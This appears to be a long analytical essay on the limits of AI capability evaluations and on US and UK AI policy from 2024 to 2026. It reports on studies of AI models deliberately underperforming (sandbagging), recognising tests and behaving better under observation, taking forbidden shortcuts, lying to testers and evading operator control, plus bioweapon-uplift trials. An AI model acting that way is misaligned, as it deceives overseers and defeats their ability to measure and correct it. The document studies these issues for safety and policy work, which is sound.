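In a December 2024 paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more training, and evaluators have no principled way to know when they have tried everything.

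Barnett and Thiergart's main example was CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta had released a few months earlier, which includes tests of whether a model can exploit buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it. They report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of these flaws in the original test. With new tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could make several.

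Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, had been working since mid-2023 on tools that help language models find software flaws. They tried the tools on Meta's benchmark, but thought the original test was unrealistically hard because it gave the model an entire program and required a single string of text in reply, with no room for reasoning. Without retraining the model, they let it reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, and their system automatically checked whether an answer worked.

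The 5% figure is really an average score that includes partial credit. When Glazunov and Brand ran the original test again, none of the models they tried fully solved a single problem. The change was therefore even larger than the percentages suggest. The scores of the four models also differed far more with tools than without:

| Model | Original test, one attempt | With tools, one attempt | With tools, ten attempts |
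|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 40% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 71% | 100% |

If a regulator in early 2024 had required strong protections for any model that scored at least 50%, Meta's result would have put GPT-4 Turbo at a tenth of the threshold. A few months later, the same model would have crossed it on the first attempt. Repeating the original test would not have revealed the problem, because 20 attempts raised the score only to 20%, and Glazunov and Brand expected it to level off at around 50%.

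The regulator would also have had to specify the number of attempts, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below the threshold with one attempt and far above it with ten. The wording of the prompt mattered too. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% with tools and 20 attempts, but up to 72% after the researchers added a sentence telling it to find a flaw in the program and exploit it. A 50% threshold is therefore meaningless unless the rule also specifies how hard the evaluators must try to get a high score.

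High scores can mislead too, because a model that passes a test may not have the skill the test is supposed to measure. In a second set of tests, on a different kind of memory flaw, GPT-4 Turbo scored as high as 76% with tools. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs contained an easier, unintended way to cause a crash. After they removed it, the model's best score fell to 55%.

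A perfect score would not have shown that GPT-4 Turbo was a dangerous hacker, either. Every program in the benchmark was known to contain a flaw, but much of a security researcher's work is finding out where to look. Glazunov and Brand thought models still had to improve substantially before they would affect that work. Models have improved enormously since 2024, but the example still shows how much a score can change without any change to the model.

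### Evaluators against attackers

Barnett and Thiergart thought this problem was less serious for misuse than for some other dangers. Attackers can't misuse an ability they can't bring out of a model, so evaluators don't need to find everything a model can do, as long as they can find more than attackers can. Developers can help by giving evaluators versions of the model that haven't been trained to refuse, and by letting them fine-tune it. Evaluators lose most of this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them.

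NIST's draft had used a similar standard, advising companies to compare their testers' skills, resources and time with those of a likely attacker and to account for any gap. This is probably manageable when the attacker is an amateur, but much harder when it is a government, since governments have large budgets and keep their abilities secret. Barnett and Thiergart thought that such well-equipped attackers might not bother with a model that was no better than their own experts, unless it let them automate attacks on a large scale.

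When the danger comes from the model itself, evaluators have to bring out nearly everything the model can do, including things that no human has thought of. They also have to find out what it would tend to do, which Barnett and Thiergart call its "propensities". One method is a honeypot, a staged situation in which the model could do harm and apparently get away with it. Harmful behavior in a honeypot reveals a problem, but its absence doesn't show that the model is safe, because the model might have recognized the setup.

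A developer who finds that a finished model would help terrorists can still decide not to release it, but by then a misaligned model might already have caused a disaster during training or internal use.

This asymmetry is real, but it was smaller in 2024 than the two papers suggest. The GPT-4 Turbo example concerns misuse. Security researchers outside Meta got much better results from the model than the benchmark had by giving it better tools, and a skilled attacker could have done the same. Barnett and Thiergart accept this and write that current misuse evaluations would very probably miss important threats or abilities. They claim only that evaluators could in principle do well enough.

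Deliberate underperformance can also defeat a misuse test. A model that hides a skill from everyone also hides it from attackers, so little harm follows unless someone trains the model to use the skill. But a model that performs badly only when it recognizes a test could fool the evaluators and then help an attacker who looks like any other user. Barnes had described another way a misuse test could fail, in which a model that can earn money and run copies of itself puts more effort into a weapons problem than the evaluators did.

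The standard for autonomous systems may, however, be too strict for weak models. A model also has to find a way to use its own abilities, and one that fails even with skilled people helping it, as GPT-4 did in ARC's tests, would probably fail alone. This reasoning becomes less reliable as models approach the skill of the people testing them, and it does not hold if a model is good at hiding what it can do. The asymmetry therefore mattered less for the models of 2024 than for the later ones that worried MIRI.

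### Warning signs that come too late

Because some models may be too dangerous to train, companies also try to predict what their next model will be able to do. They look for precursors, easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart thought this was the weakest part of the method, because nobody can show that a precursor has to come first or that there will be enough time to react between the two.

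Anthropic's first policy illustrates how much depends on that gap. With a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the sixfold gap that the company aimed for would always let a test find the warning sign in time. If the gap is smaller, the result depends on when the tests happen to fall. When the warning sign is equally likely to appear at any stage between two tests, measured in multiples of compute, the chance that the danger arrives first is 1 − ln g / ln 4 for a gap of g between 1 and 4:

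| Actual gap between warning sign and danger | Chance that the danger arrives before the next test |
|---|---|
| Fourfold or more | 0% |
| Threefold | 21% |
| Twofold | 50% |
| No gap | 100% |

Testing more often helps if the gap between the two abilities is small, but not if they appear together. Barnett and Thiergart thought this could happen if both had the same cause. A new elicitation method could also improve both at once in a model that had already passed its tests.

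MIRI's researchers considered one of the assumptions about future models fairly easy to satisfy. Evaluators can probably track what goes into a model, such as computing power, data and better algorithms, if developers have to report it honestly. Turning those inputs into a reliable forecast is harder, because forecasters normally earn trust through a long record of predictions, and there may be only a few more generations of models before one is dangerous.

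### Margins, stronger elicitation and training

An obvious response is to leave a safety margin, but it is hard to decide how large it should be. NIST suggested a margin in its draft, and Barnett and Thiergart also wanted limits "much more conservative" than would be needed if the tests were reliable.

A wide enough margin can make a poor test safe, but only by restricting many harmless models. In the cyber tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from Meta's 5% to 71%, a factor of about 14. A regulator who knew this in advance could have kept the 50% limit for a model's true ability and set the warning level on the original test at 50 / 14, or about 3.5%. Meta's score of 5% would have triggered the warning, but the 2% that Glazunov and Brand got when they repeated the test would not. The factor also varied widely between models. Tools raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score about fourfold and Gemini 1.5 Pro's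 about fortyfold, although rounding makes both figures approximate. A warning level of 1% would have flagged Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it would also have flagged GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored only 21% even with tools and 20 attempts.

Better elicitation would reduce the margin a regulator needs. The cyber example supports both this reply and MIRI's argument, since better elicitation revealed the model's ability. Evaluators who give a model good tools and many attempts should be surprised less often, though they still cannot be sure that somebody else won't find a better method later.

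Fine-tuning goes further, because it can train a model to complete the task, which makes it harder for the model to hold back. Barnett and Thiergart thought this might work where people can write down the right answers, as they can for known software flaws. They said it would not work for abilities that no human has, because "we can't train on examples we don't have."

Reinforcement learning partly answers that objection. It rewards a model for results, so the developer needs only a way to recognize success. For example, an automatic check can detect when a program crashes and reward the model for finding the flaw, even if nobody knew the flaw existed. But a model learns this way only from what it tries, so it can't be rewarded for a successful approach it never attempts.

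### Evidence on underperformance and test recognition

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was mostly a theoretical concern for evaluators when Barnett and Thiergart wrote their papers. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have made it more concrete.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to perform below their ability on certain tasks. Some of the models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out the hidden skill, but fine-tuning on examples of good work quickly recovered it. This fits Barnett and Thiergart's earlier prediction that evaluators can recover a hidden skill if they have correct examples, and have more trouble without them.

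In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify them. The second team classified only one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. Yet training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It also improved some of the honest models, so it was a poor way to tell the two kinds apart, but an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to.

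The researchers had trained the models to underperform, so these results may not hold for a model that worked out its own strategy. Such a model might be easier to catch, if it revealed its plan by reasoning about it, or harder, if it adapted to whatever the evaluators tried. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, noted that the promising methods require more access to a model than outside evaluators often get. Barnett and Thiergart had asked that auditors get the same access as developers.

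Models can also underperform without special training, as one did in OpenAI and Apollo Research's chemistry test. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that hints about a test's consequences were enough to lower performance on some tasks. On programming tasks, however, models wrote that they intended to fail but still produced correct code. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models with stronger reasoning were more prone to underperform when told to, so the problem may grow as models improve. In all of these experiments, researchers had trained the model to fail, told it to fail, or given it a reason to.

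Evidence is also growing that models recognize tests. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during simulations designed to reveal bad behavior. In 43% of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to recognize the test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) took these figures from the company's safety report and complained that the report omitted how much the model's behavior changed and in which direction. According to Forkast, OpenAI similarly found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned openly about the testing process more often than its predecessor did.

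One small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.

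Most of this evidence on test recognition concerns how models behave rather than what they can do, so it supports MIRI's asymmetry. A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested makes alignment test results look too good, but it may still answer a chemistry question as well as it can unless it has a reason not to.

### Better tests for the smaller danger

Barnett and Thiergart's analysis implies that regulation based on testing would be most reliable for the danger that MIRI considered smaller. Tests work best when the danger comes from amateurs who use known methods, have limited access to the model and can do no harm until the company releases it. They work worst when a highly capable model has aims of its own and abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

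Misuse tests are still useful to someone who shares MIRI's priorities. A model that passes a hacking test has shown an ability that matters whether an attacker or the model itself uses it. Barnett and Thiergart wanted evaluations to continue, partly because a worrying result can build support for restrictions. They thought a test result could mark the last point at which someone must act, but that waiting for one might be dangerous. Misuse tests do harm when people treat a reassuring result as evidence about loss of control.

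Anthropic made both kinds of judgment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in which models behaved unexpectedly during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The company could compare the model with a defined threshold for weapons, but it changed its view of misalignment because something had already gone wrong.

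The analysis also implies that Karnofsky's hope of reusing protections built for weapons against loss of control can be only partly met. A test of how well a model helps a novice cannot be reused to test the model's goals. Other parts of the system are easier to reuse. Barnett and Thiergart recommended independent audits, strict limits that halt development, and stronger security, and noted that protections against disloyal employees would also help to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. They also wanted companies to keep watching for signs of misalignment and to fund research into better methods. They wrote that "we do not have an adequate answer" to the question of how to ensure that AI systems are safe.

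The American government was slow to produce the misalignment guidance that MIRI had asked for. NIST revised its draft in January 2025 after receiving comments from more than 70 experts. It added long appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The revised version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), acknowledges uncertainty more openly than the first and calls its methods "nascent", but a footnote excludes accidental harm.

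In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance that came closer to MIRI's request. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* covers what the agencies call "control incidents", in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's restrictions although nobody told it to. The agencies do not treat an attacker tricking the agent as the main cause of a control incident. They advise developers to limit agents' network access, close off ways for them to copy model weights, and prepare to shut them down quickly. They also advise expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses in developers' security often, whether or not a test has shown that they can.

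## Laws written around weapons and cyberattacks, 2024 and 2025

NIST's guidance on misuse was voluntary, and its first draft was still open for comment in August 2024, when the California legislature passed SB 1047. The bill, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have given the largest AI developers a legal duty to guard against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Because the bill dealt mainly with weapons and cyberattacks, people who feared losing control of AI had to decide whether it was worth supporting. Russell and the Future of Life Institute thought it was. Soares later judged that the bill had, at best, done no good.

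### How SB 1047 defined critical harm

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers had to take reasonable care to keep these models from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
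- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The entries on weapons and cyberattacks apply whether the attacker is a person or the model itself. The entry on crimes covers a model acting largely alone. A court would only have to decide whether the same conduct by a human would be a crime, and would not have to determine the model's goals, which is the hardest question about loss of control.

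The bill, like Karnofsky's later tripwires, did not distinguish between disasters above its threshold, so a long blackout and human extinction would both have counted as critical harms.

The legislature also wrote a version of uplift into the bill. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier draft, analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, made the comparison more directly, with a test of whether the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. That draft also set a stricter standard of proof, creating a special category for models whose developers could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability with a margin for safety. The final bill replaced this with reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that this standard did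 not require anyone to prove anything or prevent every harm.

Several duties would have helped with loss of control. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down promptly and a written plan for when to do so. The developer's tests had to account for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or new tools, which had sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores that summer. The plan also had to cover whether the model could help create another powerful model in a dangerous way. Developers would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request, or whose weights escaped, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

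These duties had gaps. The shutdown rule covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it did not apply to a copy that had escaped. The ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted training and reasonable evaluation, although a misaligned model might do damage during those stages.

The bill's opening findings contain little of this. They warn about AI that is not "properly subject to human controls", but the threats they name are weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons.

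### Who supported the bill

SB 1047 arose partly from older concerns about AI risk. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* recounts how an acquaintance of the blog's author explained these concerns to a state senator, who took them to heart and began to think about how to help.

Russell signed a letter supporting the bill on August 7, 2024, along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They began with the danger that people would misuse AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, then wrote that autonomous agents, and systems more capable than humans, would compound these risks. Russell had put control first in his Senate testimony a year earlier, but four people signed the letter,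 so its order is weak evidence of how he ranked the risks himself.

The letter is better evidence of how much he was willing to concede. In 2023 he had wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross certain red lines. The letter praises SB 1047 for requiring no license or government permission and for letting companies assess their own risks. Bengio and colleagues called the bill a necessary first step because Congress was gridlocked.

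They also replied to investors who called the dangers science fiction, arguing that if this was true, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. Christiano had made a similar argument for responsible scaling policies. The argument is weaker for a law that requires annual audits, because companies have to pay for those even if the dangers are imaginary.

The Future of Life Institute also supported the bill. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote that the bill would have made companies do basic testing to prevent "catastrophic accidents or misuse". He listed the remaining dangers as cyberattacks, autonomous crimes and biological weapons, which closely follows the bill's own categories. Brief searches found no first-hand statement on the bill made before the veto by Yudkowsky, MIRI as an organization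 or Tegmark personally, though they may have made one.

Some supporters talked only about misuse. In September, employees of leading AI companies published a statement that gave cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons as examples of severe risk. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the signatories included Hinton and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, a problem that neither example describes.

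### Soares's case against palatable arguments

In June 2025 Soares published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay that MIRI also published, in which he described his advice to people he knew who had helped draft SB 1047. He had urged them to write explicitly about the threat of extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. One drafter took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded instead that the mild message had failed. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both sounded to Soares as if they thought the argument was about an ordinary industry.

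Soares's broader complaint is about people who fear superintelligence but talk to officials about AI-enabled bioweapons because they expect a better reception. He thought this used up their time with officials, confused anyone trying to understand the situation, and could turn potential allies into opponents if they agreed about the greater danger but not the smaller one. He also thought that listeners can often tell when someone is holding back. His charge is much the same as calling the bioweapons argument a distraction, though he did not use that word in the essay.

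Soares described a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that AI might improve itself and wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

This objection does not apply to people who really are most worried about bioweapons. Soares suggested asking whether the same advocates would still put AI-enabled bioweapons first if the whole world already considered the race to superintelligence suicidal. He bet that many would not, and that they had chosen the subject because they thought it would be accepted.

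A comment below the essay describes SB 1047's effect on the public conversation as "somewhere between neutral and quite bad". Soares wrote it, since the commenter mentions his own advice on the bill and persuading Yudkowsky that the world was ready for their book. He argued that the bill had falsely implied both that nobody could talk about AI killing everyone and be taken seriously, and that annual safety reports from AI companies would deal with the problem fairly well.

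It is unfair to summarize the bill as "annual safety reports", because it would also have required outside audits and a means of shutdown, and barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models. But the bill's supporters had praised it as "remarkably light-touch", which gave the public some reason to think the danger was modest.

A remark by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, illustrates what Soares was worried about. *The AI Security era has begun*, a February 2025 issue of the newsletter Transformer, quotes him on the risks that might justify regulating open models. He named biological weapons, cybercrime and hacking that endangers national security, and called these "the highest-level existential risk that you want to guard against". Founding thinkers had used "existential risk" mainly for dangers such as runaway AI. Obernolte added that these were the examples people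 cited most often, so he may have been repeating what advocates had told him.

When Soares judged evaluations "at least harmless" in 2023, he was assessing tests that companies run on their models. In 2025 he was assessing the impression a law gives the public about the danger, which can be misleading even if the tests it requires are harmless. He may have held both views all along, since he gave his advice while the bill was still in preparation and had kept a version of the essay in his drafts for years. By 2025 he still ranked the dangers the same way, but he was more optimistic about what candor could achieve because officials and readers of the forthcoming book had responded better than he expected.

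### The replies to Soares

One participant, apparently the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack. He asked which opponents would have supported it, and said the AI companies and investors who had lobbied for the veto surely would not have. He also thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of AI takeover, although it fell far short of what he wanted.

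Soares said he remembered expecting, when he gave his advice, that a franker bill would be less likely to pass, though he admitted this might be hindsight. He thought it would have improved the public conversation and would have mattered more if it passed. He added that since Newsom had vetoed the actual bill, a different one might well have had a better chance.

That last argument depends on Shlegeris's question. Suppose a mild bill had a 50% chance of becoming law and a frank one 20%. If the frank bill would pass only in situations where the mild one would too, its chance after the mild bill's veto is zero. If the two outcomes are independent, its chance is still 20%. So the frank bill could have done better only by winning over people who rejected the mild one. Soares could point to the official at the dinner as one such person, but he named nobody who could have changed the outcome in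 Sacramento.

Soares's other evidence has similar limits. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. This is impressive for a book that predicts human extinction, but praising a book doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. The drafter who had taken the veto as proof against Soares's advice conceded that the endorsements were slightly changing their view of what people would accept, but noted that success with frankness in 2025 did not show it would have worked in 2023. It is also unclear whether Vance had merely misunderstood the message, since he wrote in February 2025 that the risks of AI were either overstated or difficult to avoid.

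Another commenter doubted that everyone who shared Soares's fears could honestly call for a halt. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may think a badly designed halt would make many futures worse. The commenter compared calling for a halt to Iranian leftists' demand for an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. A different participant sided with Soares against the bill and thought that, if a stronger and clearer version was politically impossible, no bill would have been better than the one that went forward.

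Another reply is that partial laws, and even failed ones, build the capacity to do more, much as in Karnofsky's foothold argument. The vetoed SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and a yearly audit, which later legislators could have extended to other dangers. Soares blamed the bill for hardening some politicians against regulation, but the fight over it also produced allies. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* lists a coalition of more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of leading AI companies, several large unions and some 180 artists. Newsom also appointed experts to recommend rules, and their report became the basis for California's next bill.

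### The British and American institutes drop "safety"

Governments were moving toward the framing that Soares criticized. On February 14, 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle insisted the institute's work would not change.

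The press release does not mention loss of control, but the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, addressed it in a separate statement that Transformer reproduced. He said that bad actors were not the only threat and that the institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves", citing an international report led by Bengio. The institute's later work supports these assurances, since it took part in the 2025 experiment on whether testers can detect models that deliberately underperform.

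Reactions depended partly on what people thought the renamed institute had given up. Fortune (2025) quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, who regretted that the renamed institute would no longer work on bias and discrimination. Transformer argued that the change would help efforts against catastrophic risk, because Republicans had rejected whole packages of AI policy over the parts about ethics. It also called the new name an attempt to please President Trump.

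The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, came closest to the misalignment objection in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" to harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared looking only at misuse to worrying about who was flying an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane was safe. It wanted the US government's institute to cover both. None of these reactions came from a founding thinker.

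On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute, whose draft guidance MIRI had criticized. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stayed within NIST. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick said its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI would also look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

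A center that kept strictly to "demonstrable" risks would start with those that are easiest to test for, so it would take up loss of control late, however likely that might be. But Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as," which left room for other risks.

Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a deeper shift in what the country wanted from AI policy. Soares's essay, published about three weeks after Lutnick's announcement, mentions neither institute.

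### SB 53 and loss of control

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, at the end of September 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had helped sponsor SB 1047, called SB 53 that bill's "weaker sequel" in *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, but the new law is more explicit about loss of control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes the legislature's concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lists a model's evasion of human control among the ways a catastrophe can occur.

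| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level help in making or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | By a model, or by people following its precise instructions | By a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Other acts by a model | Serious crimes with limited human oversight | Certain crimes without meaningful oversight; evading the control of its developer or user |
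| Smallest disaster that counts | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Main duties | Test, prepare for shutdown, hold back unreasonably dangerous models, hire auditors | Publish safety plans and risk assessments, report serious incidents |

SB 1047 would have covered a cyberattack by a hacker who followed a model's instructions, but SB 53's definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful supervision. A criminal could still start such an attack, so this isn't purely a rule about rogue AI. But of the law's categories, only the one on weapons help covers a model assisting a person step by step.

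Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says these include a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's office gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well the controls meant to stop it from helping with bioweapons are working. The developer must report that deception to the state if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

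Late amendments weakened the law's incident-reporting requirements. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the changes limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. If a developer lost control of a model but nobody was hurt, the incident might therefore go unreported, unless the model had also used deception that raised the risk. For someone worried about an AI takeover, a harmless incident is a more useful warning than a harmful one, because there may still be time to act on it.

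SB 53 partly settles the argument between Soares and SB 1047's drafters. Soares had advised being frank about the danger and regulating it strictly. SB 53 was somewhat franker than SB 1047 and much less strict, and Newsom signed it. This suggests that a bill can name loss of control and still become law, and that the drafters were probably right about the value of milder duties. But SB 53 is less blunt than Soares wanted, and the politics had changed by 2025, when the governor's own experts had reported growing evidence for both weapons risks and loss of control.

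Russell welcomed SB 53, saying that AI companies still faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, a comparison also made in the 2024 letter. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute applauded Newsom for signing the bill (Kleinman, 2025, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*).

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version limited critical harm to harm caused through weapons of mass destruction or through serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Like SB 1047, it therefore covered a rogue model only once the model did something criminal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

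Illinois adopted one of the duties that California had dropped, annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required.

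## What the bioweapons trials found, 2024 to 2026

California's SB 53 lists expert-level help in making a weapon among the ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe. When the state's legislators began considering the subject in early 2024, hardly anyone had measured whether models gave people that kind of help. Researchers have since run several trials with human volunteers, with results ranging from slightly worse performance to a fourfold improvement. The results differ largely because the volunteers had different tasks. Models have clearly helped people answer questions and write plans, but nobody has yet shown that they help beginners finish difficult laboratory work.

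### The RAND and OpenAI studies of January 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a report from the research organization RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 12 teams of three people plan a biological attack. Each team played one of four attackers, such as a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four teams could use only the internet, while the other eight could also use one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Specialists in biology and security scored the written plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

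Plans written with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). No plan in either group was good enough to carry out. But 12 teams is a very small sample, and the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. One of the chatbots also refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, so the trial partly measured the chatbot's safeguards.

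Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three teams, all with chatbots. Two had little experience with biology or AI, and they came last and third from last of the 15. The other team was skilled at getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and it came first, although fewer experts scored its plan. Mouton and colleagues checked the chat logs and concluded that this team had done well by reading the scientific literature carefully.

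OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared about a week later. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher on accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

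Only the biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so nobody can tell whether they gained more than the students because they knew what to ask or because their model would answer. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and cautioned against relying on statistical significance alone, since a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

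### Whether the biology case was overstated

Early skeptics argued that terrorists could learn nothing from chatbots that they couldn't find with a search engine. RAND's study seemed to support them, because it found that the chatbots' worrying answers mostly repeated information already online. Some people who had spread warnings about the danger took this finding seriously. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that its author had shared earlier claims about the danger and thought it important to publicize a negative result.

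OpenAI had measured a gain that it could not distinguish from chance, but other readers claimed more than the data supported. A LessWrong post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, and *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search in aiding bioweapon development*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the additional risk as "negligible".

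Walsh (2024) made a similar complaint about RAND in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Walsh wrote that RAND may have overstated its findings when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because the teams had only produced plans. The same weakness would have affected a finding of increased risk, since a much better plan would not have shown that anyone could carry it out.

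The other answer to the skeptics was to collect better evidence. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, argued for taking the danger seriously and reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory had been studying since July how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks.

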